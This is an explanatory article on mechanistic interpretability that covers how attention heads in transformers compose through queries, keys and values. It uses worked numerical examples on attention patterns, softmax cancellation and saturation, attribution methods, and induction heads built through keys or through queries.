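# Query, key and value composition between attention heads: effects on attention patterns and how each is measured

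## How an attention head chooses where to read and what to copy

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. Most of its parts process each position separately, but attention heads take information from some positions and add it at others. A model has many heads, arranged in layers. GPT-2 Small, which researchers often study because it is small, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

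A head in a later layer receives input that includes the outputs of heads in earlier layers. When the later head uses an earlier head's output, the two heads compose. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes composition through the later head's queries, keys and values. Query and key composition change which positions the later head attends to. Value composition changes what information the head copies from those positions but not its attention pattern, so it can't be detected from that pattern.

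### The residual stream

Each token enters the model as a vector of d_model numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small), which the model looks up in a table called the embedding. Every component after that computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to what is already there. The running total is the residual stream, and each position has its own:

x_i = embedding of token i + outputs of all earlier components at position i

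The components are attention layers, which consist of heads, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each position separately. Elhage and colleagues found MLP layers hard to interpret and studied models with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. Much of the theory of composition comes from these simplified models.

A component reads from the stream by multiplying x_i by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. Because writing is only addition, an early output stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this, apparently to free up space in the stream.

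At the end of the model, an unembedding matrix W_U turns the final x_i into logits, which are raw scores for each token in the vocabulary as the next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by their sum.

### One head, in order

x_i is a column vector throughout. A head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each shrink a residual vector from d_model numbers to d_head numbers (64 in GPT-2 Small), and W_O expands the result back to d_model numbers.

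1. At every position, the head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. The query encodes what position i is looking for, the key what position i offers for matching, and the value what it passes on if another position attends to it.
2. For each pair of positions, the head takes the dot product of one position's query with the other's key and scales it: s_ij = q_iᵀ k_j / √d_head. This is the attention score.
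3. A causal mask sets s_ij to minus infinity wherever j comes after i. Without it, the model could predict the next token by looking at it.
4. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1: A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im). The masked entries become zero. The matrix A is the attention pattern.
5. The head averages the values with those weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
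6. It multiplies r_i by W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

The scaling in step 2 comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. The paper points out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head. When d_head is 64, the standard deviation is 8, and scores that large push softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish and training stalls. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1.

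Vaswani and colleagues instead stacked the results of a layer's heads into one long vector and multiplied it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to summing a separate contribution W_O r_i from each head, where each head's W_O is its block of the large matrix. We can therefore treat each head as making its own addition to the stream, and the idea of one head feeding another depends on this.

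Now substitute the definitions of query, key and value into the steps above. The small vectors drop out, and two formulas remain:

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

head output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

W_QK is the core of the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_OV is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, given where it attends. The two matrices share no weights. Both are large (768 by 768 in GPT-2 Small) but have rank at most d_head, so a head can read from only a small subspace of the residual stream.

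Notation for these matrices varies across the literature. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write residual vectors as rows, which transposes every matrix. Elhage and colleagues use columns, as here, but omit the √d_head. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) also uses columns and extends both circuits to the vocabulary, placing the embedding matrix W_E on both sides of W_QK, and W_U and W_E around W_OV. The extended QK matrix gives a score for any pair of tokens, and the extended OV matrix gives the effect on every logit of attending to a given token. Both matrices apply directly to heads in the first layer, where the residual stream contains only embeddings.

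### Three tokens with numbers

Suppose a model processes the sentence "The dogs bark" with a residual stream of five entries per position. The first four entries mark, in order, whether the token is an article, whether it is a noun, whether it is a verb, and whether it is plural. The fifth starts at zero. The head has d_head = 1, so its query, key and value are single numbers and the scaling divides by 1. W_Q reads the verb entry with weight 2, W_K reads the noun entry with weight 1, and W_V reads the plural entry with weight 1. W_O writes to the fifth entry with weight 1.

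| Position | Token | x_i before the head | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | dogs | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | bark | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only one pair gets a nonzero score: "bark" reading "dogs", with s_32 = 2 × 1 = 2. The third row of scores is therefore (0, 2, 0). Exponentiating gives (1, 7.39, 1), and dividing by the total of 9.39 gives weights of 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, with rounding. The full pattern, with what the head writes at each position, looks like this:

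| Reading position | The | dogs | bark | Written to the fifth entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dogs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| bark | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

Row i shows where position i reads, and column j shows which positions read from j. Each row adds up to 1, but a column need not. The "dogs" column, for example, has 0.5 in the row for "dogs" and 0.79 in the row for "bark". At "bark", the head attends mostly to the noun before the verb and copies the information that it is plural.

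The row for "dogs" is less meaningful. Its query is zero, so its two available scores tie, and softmax splits the weight evenly because the weights must sum to one. Real heads often have to assign weight when no position is relevant. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* explains that some models have a special token at the start of the text, which a head can attend to when it is effectively switched off. A column of large weights in an attention pattern can therefore have little significance. Elhage and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at the source position, which tends to be small at positions used this way.

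Changing one input at a time shows how separate the two circuits are. If we replace "dogs" with "dog", the plural entry becomes 0. This affects the head only through the value, so the scores and attention weights stay the same, but the head writes 0 at "bark" instead of 0.79. If we instead keep "dogs" and erase the verb entry at position 3, the query there becomes 0. This changes the attention weights to one third each, so the head writes 0.33.

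The example is simpler than a trained model because its five entries have names. In a trained model, no single coordinate of the residual stream has a special meaning, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same behaviour. Information lies along directions that researchers have to find. After a few layers, position 2 of a real model also holds whatever earlier components have added to the word "dogs". For this reason, Nanda warns that heads move information between positions rather than between tokens.

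This makes one circuit easier to study than the other. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) notes that anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it directly, while the value is a dense vector whose coordinates need not match anything a person can name. However, the attention pattern is the wrong place to look for value composition.

### Logits and ablation

Suppose the unembedding matrix gives the fifth entry a weight of 2 in the logit for "together", a word that is more likely after a plural subject than a singular one. At "bark", the head then adds 2 × 0.79, or about 1.57, to that logit.

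Ablation is the standard experiment for checking such a claim. The researcher runs the model with one component's contribution removed or replaced, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and compares the result with the original. The simplest replacement is zero. Zeroing this head's output leaves the fifth entry at "bark" empty and lowers the logit for "together" by 1.57.

In a model with more layers, the drop would be harder to interpret. Every later component that reads the fifth entry would also get a different input, so its output would change. The measured effect on the logit is the total across all of these routes, and it does not identify which later heads used the removed head's output or through which input.

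### How a later head picks up the output

After the head has written, the residual vector at "bark" is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.79). A head in any later layer applies its own W_Q, W_K and W_V to that sum, and the 0.79 enters its computation wherever one of those matrices has weight on the fifth entry. Call the earlier head the writer and the later one the reader. The writer's output can then enter in three places:

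- In Q-composition, it becomes part of the reader's query at a position and changes where that position attends.
- In K-composition, it becomes part of the reader's key at a position and changes how strongly other positions attend to that one.
- In V-composition, it becomes part of the reader's value at a position and changes what the reader copies from there, with the reader's attention pattern unchanged.

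An earlier head's output can affect more than one of a later head's queries, keys and values at once, because the later head computes all three from the same residual stream. The heads can be several layers apart, since the output stays in the stream until something cancels it. Two heads in the same layer can't compose because both read the stream before either adds to it.

A later head can read an earlier head's output but doesn't necessarily do so. Elhage and colleagues report that d_head is typically between a tenth and a hundredth of d_model, so two heads can easily use parts of the residual stream that barely overlap. Still, GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other, and the later head in each pair has three inputs, which makes 28,512 possible connections to check.

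The formulas here leave out layer normalization, which affects all of those connections. Before each read, and again before the unembedding, the model subtracts the mean of the residual vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. (Vaswani and colleagues normalized after each layer, but Jurafsky and Martin note that normalizing beforehand works better, and it has become the common choice.) Elhage and colleagues observe that everything except the division can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights and biases, which leaves a single rescaling factor for each position. That factor depends on the whole vector, so removing one writer's output from the stream slightly changes the strength at which the reader receives everything else at that position.

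## 2021: How query and key composition change a later head's attention

Elhage and colleagues introduced the three kinds of composition in December 2021 and distinguished query and key composition from value composition. In value composition, a later head moves information that an earlier head has already moved. The combined effect is also a movement of information, so they treat the pair as an extra "virtual" head. Query and key composition don't reduce to a virtual head in this way, because they change the later head's attention pattern.

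Most of the differences between Q- and K-composition arise because each query corresponds to a row of the attention pattern, each key corresponds to a column, and softmax normalizes only along rows.

### Expanding the attention score

Split the reader's input at each position into two parts, x_i = b_i + o_i. Here o_i is what the writer added at position i, and b_i is everything else in the residual stream: the embedding, the other heads and any MLP layers. Putting this into the formula for the attention score and multiplying out gives four terms:

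√d_head · s_ij = b_iᵀ W_QK b_j + o_iᵀ W_QK b_j + b_iᵀ W_QK o_j + o_iᵀ W_QK o_j

All four terms of the attention score use the later head's W_QK. In each term, o is the earlier head's output and b is the rest of the residual stream, at either the query position i or the source position j. The baseline term, b_iᵀ W_QK b_j, doesn't involve the earlier head. The query-side term, o_iᵀ W_QK b_j, uses the earlier head's output at the query position, and the key-side term, b_iᵀ W_QK o_j, uses it at the source position. The interaction term, o_iᵀ W_QK o_j, uses it at both positions.

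The expansion is exact because the score is linear in each of the two residual vectors. Wang (2026) derives the same four terms in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*.

Elhage and colleagues wrote the expansion with tensors, for a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each term has the form A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. A_q describes how information moved between positions before it reached the query, A_k does the same for the key, and W describes how the two multiply into a score. If no head moved the information, the entry is the identity, Id. With a single writer whose attention pattern is A and whose output-value matrix is W_OV, the two notations match up as follows:

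| Where the writer enters | Term in the score | Tensor form | Core of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | b_iᵀ W_QK b_j | Id ⊗ Id ⊗ W | W_QK |
| Query | o_iᵀ W_QK b_j | A ⊗ Id ⊗ W | W_OVᵀ W_QK |
| Key | b_iᵀ W_QK o_j | Id ⊗ A ⊗ W | W_QK W_OV |
| Both | o_iᵀ W_QK o_j | A ⊗ A ⊗ W | W_OVᵀ W_QK W_OV |

The full W also has the embedding matrix on each side of this core, so that it takes tokens as input.

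In a one-layer model, content affects the attention score between query position i and key position j only through the tokens at those two positions. Query composition makes the score also depend on the tokens an earlier head attended to from position i, while key composition adds a dependence on the tokens it attended to from position j. The simplest form of induction head uses key composition, written in tensor form as the term Id ⊗ A ⊗ W, where A is the earlier head's attention to the previous token.

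Elhage and colleagues expanded over all the first-layer heads together, so the number of terms grows quickly with the number of heads. With 12 heads in the first layer, each side of the product has 13 parts (the embedding and 12 head outputs), which makes 169 terms. One term involves no head, 12 have a head only on the query side, 12 only on the key side, and 144 on both sides. The two heads differ in 132 of those 144 terms, so one head's output at the reading position interacts with another head's output at the source.

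The same expansion works in a model with MLP layers if each layer counts as one more part of the sum. *Copy Suppression* (2023) applies it to head L10H7 of GPT-2 Small (layer 10, head 7) on sentences where two people appear and one gives something to the other. At the end of the sentence, this head attends to the recipient's name rather than to the first mention of the giver. The paper splits the head's attention score by component on both sides and finds that the largest contributions come from heads L9H6 and L9H9 on the query side and from the first MLP layer on the key side. If L9H9 is the writer, the MLP layer's output is part of b_j, so their product belongs to the query-side term and is Q-composition, even though the matching key comes from an MLP layer rather than a head.

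Some current models use rotary embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes the matrices that produce queries and keys depend on position too. The four terms remain, but W_QK is different for each distance between i and j.

### Rows and columns

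The query at position i is used in every score in row i and in no other row, so changing it can alter only where position i attends in that head. The key at position j is used in column j, in the rows for position j and every later position, so changing it can alter how all of those positions attend.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had to account for this difference in a method for finding which parts of a model matter. The method estimates what happens when a researcher replaces a single query or key with its value from another prompt. For a query, it compares one row of attention weights before and after the replacement. For a key, it compares every row that can attend to that position and adds up the results.

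The scores change only in column j when a key changes, but the weights change across the whole of each affected row, because each row has to keep summing to one. Let Δ_ij be the change in the score s_ij. The new weights are

A′_ij = A_ij exp(Δ_ij) / Σ_m A_im exp(Δ_im)

When only the key at j has changed, Δ_im is zero for every other source m, and the formula simplifies to a statement about odds:

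log(A′_ij / (1 − A′_ij)) = log(A_ij / (1 − A_ij)) + Δ_ij

When a write changes only one key, only one score in each query's row varies, and Kramár and colleagues note that softmax is then a sigmoid function of that score. The attention weights on the other sources all rise or fall by the same factor, so their proportions to one another stay fixed. A write to one query can change those proportions, because it can raise some scores in the row and lower others.

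A key-side write can affect each row differently. If the writer changes the key at j by δk_j, the attention score from position i to j changes by Δ_ij = q_iᵀ δk_j / √d_head, which depends on the query at i. The same write can increase attention to j from one position, decrease it from another, and leave it unchanged from a third.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found that this alignment with the query can matter more than the size of the change. They added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of ten positions in Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models, and asked the model to name the position or answer that nothing had happened. They then studied a group of heads that influence whether the model reports a position. For concepts that the models located more easily, the main component of the key change was only 1.08 to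 1.22 times as large as for harder concepts, but the query's projection onto that component's direction was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. The resulting score change at the position just after the injected token was 1.76 to 5.31 times as large. The key change in these experiments came from an injected vector rather than a writer head, but the reader head computes its scores in the same way.

### An example with three sources

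Suppose a text has three tokens and the later head's queries and keys have two entries each. For simplicity, this example omits the division by √d_head. Without the earlier head's output, every query is (1, 0), and the keys at positions 1, 2 and 3 are (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1). All the scores are then zero, so each position attends equally to every position it can attend to.

Now let the writer make one of three changes:

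| Change | Weights in row 2 | Weights in row 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Add (2, 0) to the key at position 2 | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 |
| Add (2, 0) to all three keys | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Add (0, 2) to the query at position 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |

Writing to the key at position 2 raises that position's score by 2 in both rows. In row 3, the scores go from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0), and position 2 gets 0.79 of the weight. The weights on positions 1 and 3 each fall from 0.33 to 0.11 but remain equal.

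Adding the same vector to all three keys raises every score by 2, so the attention pattern is the same as it was at the start.

Writing to the query at position 3 produces the scores (2, 0, −2) in row 3 and doesn't affect row 2. Positions 1 and 3 had equal weights before, and now position 1 has about 55 times as much weight as position 3. Their keys already differed in the second entry, but the original query had a zero there, so the difference didn't affect the scores until the query changed. Adding (0, 2) to the query at position 2 instead would have changed only row 2.

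### Shifts that softmax cancels

The unchanged rows in the table are an instance of a general rule. If every score in a row goes up by the same constant c, each exponential is multiplied by e^c, both above and below the line in the softmax formula, and the factor cancels:

exp(s_ij + c) / Σ_m exp(s_im + c) = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states in a theorem that the attention pattern depends only on the differences between scores in the same row. Adding a constant to every score in a row therefore leaves the pattern unchanged. The constant can differ from row to row, which is one reason scores are hard to compare across rows. Elhage and colleagues note that QK weights aren't comparable between different query vectors, and that they saw no clearly right way to normalize them.

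For K-composition, the rule means that a writer changes the reader's attention pattern only if the dot product between the reader's query and the key change it causes varies between sources. If the writer adds the same vector to the reader's key at every source, all the scores in a row shift by the same constant and the pattern stays the same, however large the vector is.

Q-composition can change the attention pattern only if the keys vary. A change δq_i in the query adds δq_iᵀ k_j / √d_head to the score of source j. If all the keys have the same component along δq_i, every score changes by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. In the example, adding (2, 0) to the query at position 3 would not change the pattern, because the three keys have the same first entry.

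Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested a special case of this on trained models. Many transformers add a learned constant vector, called a bias, to every query and another to every key. The key bias is identical at all sources, so it should have no effect. The researchers took versions of the language model RoBERTa-large trained on three classification tasks and replaced the biases in all attention layers with random numbers between −5 and 5:

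| Task | Original accuracy | Random key biases | Random query biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.9644 | 0.9644 | 0.7007 |
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.9060 | 0.9060 | 0.4101 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.9214 | 0.9214 | 0.6434 |

They also trained GPT-2 Small from scratch with and without key biases, and the average test losses were 2.9251 and 2.9250.

The query bias matters because it multiplies keys that differ between sources. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) describes the resulting term as attention based solely on the content of the keys. This term raises the attention scores of some sources for every reading position, regardless of the content at that position.

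A writer that outputs nearly the same vector o at every position acts on the reader in the same way. In the four-term expansion, the key-side term becomes b_iᵀ W_QK o, which is constant along each row, and the interaction term becomes oᵀ W_QK o, which is constant everywhere, so both cancel in the softmax. The query-side term, oᵀ W_QK b_j, remains because it varies with the source. The constant part of a writer's output can therefore change the reader's attention only through Q-composition, even if the reader's key matrix maps it to a large vector.

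Layer normalization makes this slightly less exact. The model divides each position's residual vector by its own standard deviation σ, so a vector that is identical at every source is no longer quite identical afterward. On the query side, a write that increases σ at the reading position shrinks all the scores in that row by the same factor, apart from the query bias's contribution. Softmax doesn't cancel a common factor. If the scores (2, 0, −2) shrink by half to (1, 0, −1), the weights go from (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) to (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). A writer can therefore flatten a row a little even if the reader's query matrix maps everything it wrote to zero.

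Kamath and colleagues break each score down into a sum of contributions from pairs of interpretable features, one on the query side and one on the key side. They list as a limitation that this doesn't directly explain the attention pattern, since a researcher may also need to know why the head did not attend elsewhere. Because the sources in a row compete for attention, a large contribution to one score has no effect on the pattern if the other sources in the row receive the same contribution.

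### Why query and key effects need not add up

The interaction term, o_iᵀ W_QK o_j, is present only when the writer contributes to both the query and the key. Suppose the queries and keys in the example have a third entry that is zero at every position without the writer. The writer adds 1 to this entry in the query at position 3 and 2 in the key at position 2. Either change alone leaves the scores at zero, because it is multiplied by a zero in the other vector. Together they raise the score for position 2 in row 3 by 1 × 2 = 2, which gives position 2 0.79 of the weight in that row.

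Adding the earlier head's output to only the query or only the key has no effect on the attention weight, so a researcher who tests each side separately might conclude that the two heads don't compose. In the full model, removing the output from either side alone lowers the weight from 0.79 to 0.33. Removing it from both sides produces the same drop, so the sum of the two separate drops is twice the combined effect.

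In general, removing the writer from the query removes the query-side and interaction terms, and removing it from the key removes the key-side and interaction terms, so the sum of the two score changes includes the interaction twice. If we instead start without the writer and add it to each side separately, the sum omits the interaction.

Any method that divides the whole change between queries and keys has to assign the interaction to the queries, the keys or both. Zou and colleagues split the change in a score into the change in the key multiplied by the new query, plus the old key multiplied by the change in the query. This is exact, but it counts the interaction as part of the key's contribution. They could equally have used the old query in the first product and the new key in the second, which would have counted the interaction as part of the query's contribution. Removing the key part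 lowered the models' accuracy at naming the right position more than removing the query part did, in every model and for both groups of concepts they compared. This is good evidence that the change in the keys mattered, but it doesn't measure how much of the effect the new keys would have had with the old queries.

Wang argues that the weights limit how large the interaction term can be, so it is not a separate channel. If the reader's key side can't pick up anything from the writer (W_QK W_OV = 0), the interaction is also zero, and the same holds for the query side. Wang also used the weights to compute a form of composition score, a normalized measure of each term's strength, for all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small. The interaction's score was never more than 0.35 times the smaller of the two one-sided scores.

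This supports leaving the interaction out of a list of possible connections, but not out of an experiment on a particular prompt. In the three-entry example, the reader's weights can read the writer's output on either the query or key side, but the interaction is the whole effect because the rest of the residual stream happens to contain nothing in that direction. Doubling the writer's output doubles the query-side and key-side terms but quadruples the interaction. Wang's normalization removes this difference.

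Even when the interaction is zero, effects on the attention weights don't add, because softmax isn't linear. Suppose the original two-entry example combines the write to the key at position 2 with the write to the query at position 3. The added vectors, (2, 0) and (0, 2), have a dot product of zero, so the score changes add up to (2, 2, −2). Position 2 then gets a weight of 0.50. The key write alone raised its weight by 0.45 and the query write alone lowered it by 0.22, so adding both effects to the original 0.33 would predict 0.57.

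### When softmax hides an influence

Many methods for finding important components use gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. The gradient of an attention weight with respect to its own score is

∂A_ij / ∂s_ij = A_ij (1 − A_ij)

The derivative of an attention weight with respect to its own score is largest when the weight is 0.5 and approaches zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1. When a head attends almost entirely to one position, the softmax is saturated.

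Suppose the scores in row 3 are (0, 8, 0), and the writer supplied all 8 through the key at position 2. The weight on that position is 0.9993, and removing the writer would reduce it to 0.33, a drop of 0.67. The gradient at the current weight is about 0.00067, so a linear estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.00067, or about 0.005, which is more than a hundred times too small. Elhage and colleagues anticipated this problem for induction heads. When such a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the small gradient on the key can hide the role of the token just before it.

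Kramár and colleagues found that this happens in practice when they studied attribution patching, which multiplies the change in an activation by a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing that activation. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to produce estimates for every component in the model. In the language model Pythia-12B, however, it ranked many queries and keys low even though replacing them had large effects. Many of these replacements changed an attention weight substantially, as one would expect if saturation was the cause.

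The method computes the softmax step exactly and uses gradients only for what comes after it. For queries, it combines the queries from one prompt with the keys from the other and recalculates the attention weights. For keys, doing this separately for each position would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Only one score in each row changes at a time, so the method uses the sigmoid formula instead, which reduces the time to the square of the length. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes, and it removed many of the missed cases.

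Saturation can also hide a writer's influence in a real intervention. Suppose four writers each contribute 2 to the score of 8. Removing one leaves a score of 6 and a weight of 0.995, so the pattern barely changes, but the drop of 2 is easy to see in the scores before softmax. The head would attend to the same place without this writer, yet the writer supplies a quarter of the margin, so its importance depends on whether the question is about the pattern or the margin. Each score must again be compared with the others in its row, because a drop of 2 across the whole row would leave the pattern unchanged.

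### Which side caused a change

A changed attention pattern shows that the reader's queries or keys changed, but not which. In the example, adding (2, 0) to the key at position 2 gave row 3 the weights (0.11, 0.79, 0.11). Suppose instead that the keys have a third entry, which is 1 at position 2 and 0 elsewhere, and that the third entry of each query is initially 0. If the writer adds 2 to the third entry of the query at position 3, the scores again become (0, 2, 0) and the weights are the same.

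Looking at more rows helps distinguish key-side from query-side writes only if the writer changes few positions. A key-side write at position 2 can affect every row from the second onwards, while a single query-side write affects one row. However, writers act at every position. If this writer also adds 2 to the third entry of the query at position 2, row 2 becomes (0.12, 0.88), and the whole pattern is identical to the one the key-side write produced. A key-side write can also look like a query-side one if only one row's query responds to it.

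To separate query composition from key composition, a researcher can recompute the scores with the new keys and the old queries, then with the old keys and the new queries. If the earlier head acted through the key at position 2, the first combination reproduces the full change and the second produces none. If it acted through the queries, the results are reversed. If neither combination changes the pattern but the two together do, the effect comes from the interaction, and dividing it between the query and the key is a matter of convention.

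## 2021 to 2024: Induction built through keys and through queries

If a text contains "A B" and A comes up again, B is a reasonable prediction for the next token. An induction head makes this prediction by attending from the second A to B and raising B's logit. No head can do this alone, because the reason to attend to B is the token before it, and a head's score for two positions depends only on what those two positions contain. An earlier head has to supply the missing information, either at B, where it enters the induction head's key, or at the second A, where it enters its query.

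Elhage and colleagues found the route through keys in their 2021 models. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the route through queries. In the example used here, the text is "red fox saw red", with a special start token at position 1. The induction head should attend from the second "red", at position 5, to "fox", at position 3.

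### Through the key

The writer head is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it. It copies the previous token's identity into a part of the residual stream that the embedding does not use, so each position then holds both its own token and the previous one. Position 1 is an exception because it can attend only to itself.

| Position | Token | Writer attends to | Writer adds | Reader's key | Score from position 5 |
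|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1 | "start" | "start" | 0 |
| 2 | red | 1 | "start" | "start" | 0 |
| 3 | fox | 2 | "red" | "red" | 5 |
| 4 | saw | 3 | "fox" | "fox" | 0 |
| 5 | red | 4 | "saw" | "saw" | 0 |

The reader's W_K reads only what the writer added, and its W_Q reads only the token's own embedding. The query at position 5 therefore encodes "red", and only the key at "fox" matches it. If a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0, "fox" gets 0.97 of the attention weight. The reader's W_V reads the token's own embedding, so the head copies "fox", even though the embedding of "fox" did not affect the score.

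This is the term Id ⊗ A ⊗ W of the score expansion, where W gives a high score when two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues checked this on a trained two-layer model. If W matches tokens to themselves, its eigenvalues should be mostly positive, and so should those of the OV circuit if the head copies what it attends to. For every induction head they had identified, both sets of eigenvalues were strongly positive overall. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

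### Through the query

Here the writer is a duplicate-token head. At the second "red", it attends to the first and copies that token's position, 2, rather than its identity. The reader adds one to get 3 and attends to the position whose key encodes 3. We assume that the writer attends to the start token and adds nothing when a token has no earlier copy.

| Position | Token | Writer attends to | Writer adds | Reader's query | Reader's key | Score from position 5 |
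|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1 | nothing | zero | position 1 | 0 |
| 2 | red | 1 | nothing | zero | position 2 | 0 |
| 3 | fox | 1 | nothing | zero | position 3 | 5 |
| 4 | saw | 1 | nothing | zero | position 4 | 0 |
| 5 | red | 2 | position 2 | position 3 | position 5 | 0 |

A set of exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series in which Elhage and colleagues published, builds such a pair of heads by hand and calls the method pointer arithmetic. It relies on position embeddings made of sines and cosines. For one frequency α, position n has the two entries (cos αn, sin αn), which is a point on a circle. Moving to the next position means rotating this point by α, and a matrix can do that:

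rotation by α applied to (cos 2α, sin 2α) = (cos 3α, sin 3α)

If W_Q includes this rotation, the dot product of the new query with the embedding of position j is cos(α(3 − j)), which is largest at j = 3. With α = 90°, positions 1 to 5 give −1, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Position 7 also gives 1, so the head needs several frequencies to single out one position in a long text.

The token most similar to the second "red" is the second "red" itself, so the exercises give the writer's queries and keys eight entries. Four compare content, and four lower the score of the current position.

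Both routes need a shift by one position. In the key route, the writer makes the shift by attending one token back, and in the query route, the reader makes it by rotating the query. Ji-An and colleagues also point out that the query route resembles an established model of human memory. In that model, a repeated word brings back the context in which it first appeared, and that context cues the word that came next.

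### When the attention patterns match

The two tables give the same scores from position 5, and so the same weights. For positions 1 to 4, neither route produces a match, so each position spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can attend to. The reader's whole attention pattern is therefore the same in both cases.

Ji-An and colleagues scored the heads of GPT-2 Small for induction on a random sequence repeated twice, and L5H1 scored highest. During the first copy, this head attends mostly to the start token. During the second, it attends mostly to the token that followed the current token in the first copy. In a plot of the attention pattern, this appears as a diagonal stripe, which induction built through either keys or queries would produce.

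The key route depends on the writer's output at "fox" (position 3), while the query route depends on it at the second "red" (position 5). In the key route, the model can therefore write that output before the second "red" has appeared. Deleting the output only at position 3 would destroy the match in the key route and leave the query route unaffected, and deleting it only at position 5 would destroy the match in the query route and leave the key route unaffected.

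The patterns can also differ when A has appeared more than once, as in "red fox red hen red", again with a start token. In the key route, both "fox" and "hen" have the key "red", so each scores 5 and gets 0.49 of the weight. In the query route, the writer splits its attention between the two earlier copies of "red" and adds half of each copy's position vector. If the vectors for different positions are orthogonal, "fox" and "hen" score only 2.5 and get 0.43 of the weight each, leaving 0.14 for the other four positions. Position vectors made of slowly varying sines and cosines make this worse, because the average of positions 3 and 5 points in the same direction as position 4, which holds "red".

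### Why the query route needs position in the residual stream

The duplicate-token head can copy a token's position only if the input to its W_V contains that position. Elhage and colleagues added sinusoidal position embeddings only to the inputs of W_Q and W_K in their models, so the heads could use position to determine where to attend but couldn't copy it into their outputs.

Rotary encoding has the same effect, because it rotates only queries and keys and leaves values without positional information. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the encoding rotates entries in pairs, each pair at a different rate. A head can still learn to attend one token back, which is all the key route requires of the writing head.

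A model with rotary encoding could still compute positions. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the start token a weight of 1/i at position i, so its output depends on i. Using this for pointer arithmetic would take at least three layers rather than two: one to compute the position, one to move it and one to use it. Nearby positions are also hard to distinguish far into a text, where 1/500 and 1/501 are nearly the same.

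The query route probably forms less easily than the key route, even when the residual stream contains position embeddings. In the query route, the writer has to move positional information between tokens, and the reader has to do arithmetic on it. In the key route, the reader only compares the identities of two tokens. GPT-2 also learns a separate vector for each position, so the rotation works only if the learned vectors roughly follow sines and cosines.

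### Matching two previous tokens

A head that matches only one previous token can't choose between two earlier uses of that token. In "old red fox new red hen old red", both "fox" and "hen" follow "red", but only "fox" follows "old red". To prefer "fox", the reader has to compare the token before the current one with the token two places before each source. That takes a writer on each side:

| Source | One token back | Two tokens back | Match with "red" | Match with "old" | Total score |
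|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | red | old | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| hen | red | new | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The match with "red" is ordinary induction through the key. For the match with "old", a previous-token head copies "old" to the final "red", where it enters the query. At each source, another head copies in the token from two places earlier, which enters the key. "Fox" then gets about 20 (e³) times as much weight as "hen". If either the "old" in the query or the two-back token in the key is missing, the two sources tie.

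Elhage and colleagues write this term as A₋₁ ⊗ A₋₂ ⊗ W, where the subscripts show how far back each writer attends. They found that some two-layer models have a head that attends a little further back than the previous token, and presumed it serves this purpose. The term uses Q-composition, but the query carries a token's identity and not its position, so rotary encoding doesn't prevent this composition.

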